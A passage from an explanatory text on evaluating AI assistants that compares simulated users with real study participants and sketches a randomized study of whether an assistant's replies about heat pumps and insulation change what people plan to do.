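| Realism | Real people, usually with an assigned task | Depends on the designers' assumptions | Real people with their own tasks |
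| Can the goal change in response to the assistant? | Yes, if the task leaves room | Only in ways the designers programmed or the language model invents | Yes, and for other reasons too |

Simulated users are best for questions about the assistant. A developer who wants to know whether an update has made the assistant forget corrections can run the same thousand simulated conversations before and after the update. It doesn't matter much if the simulated user is more polite than most people, because the developer knows what the assistant should have remembered. Simulated users can also help developers discard bad versions before recruiting participants.

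Simulated users can't answer questions about what people will come to want, so researchers need real people for these. A language model playing a householder might write that it has changed its mind when given information about insulation, but this would only show what the model writes in that situation, because it has no cold house and no savings to spend.

No study has properly tested the claim that replies give people new goals, but an ordinary laboratory study could. Researchers would recruit people who are thinking about a heat pump, ask what they want, and randomly give each person one of two first replies. Both replies would state the price correctly, but only one would add that a better-insulated house can use a smaller pump. Everyone would then use the same assistant freely and say at the end what they now planned to do.

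If 10% of people planned to insulate first after the plain reply and 30% did after the other reply, a study with about 60 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could phone everyone six months later to ask what they had done.
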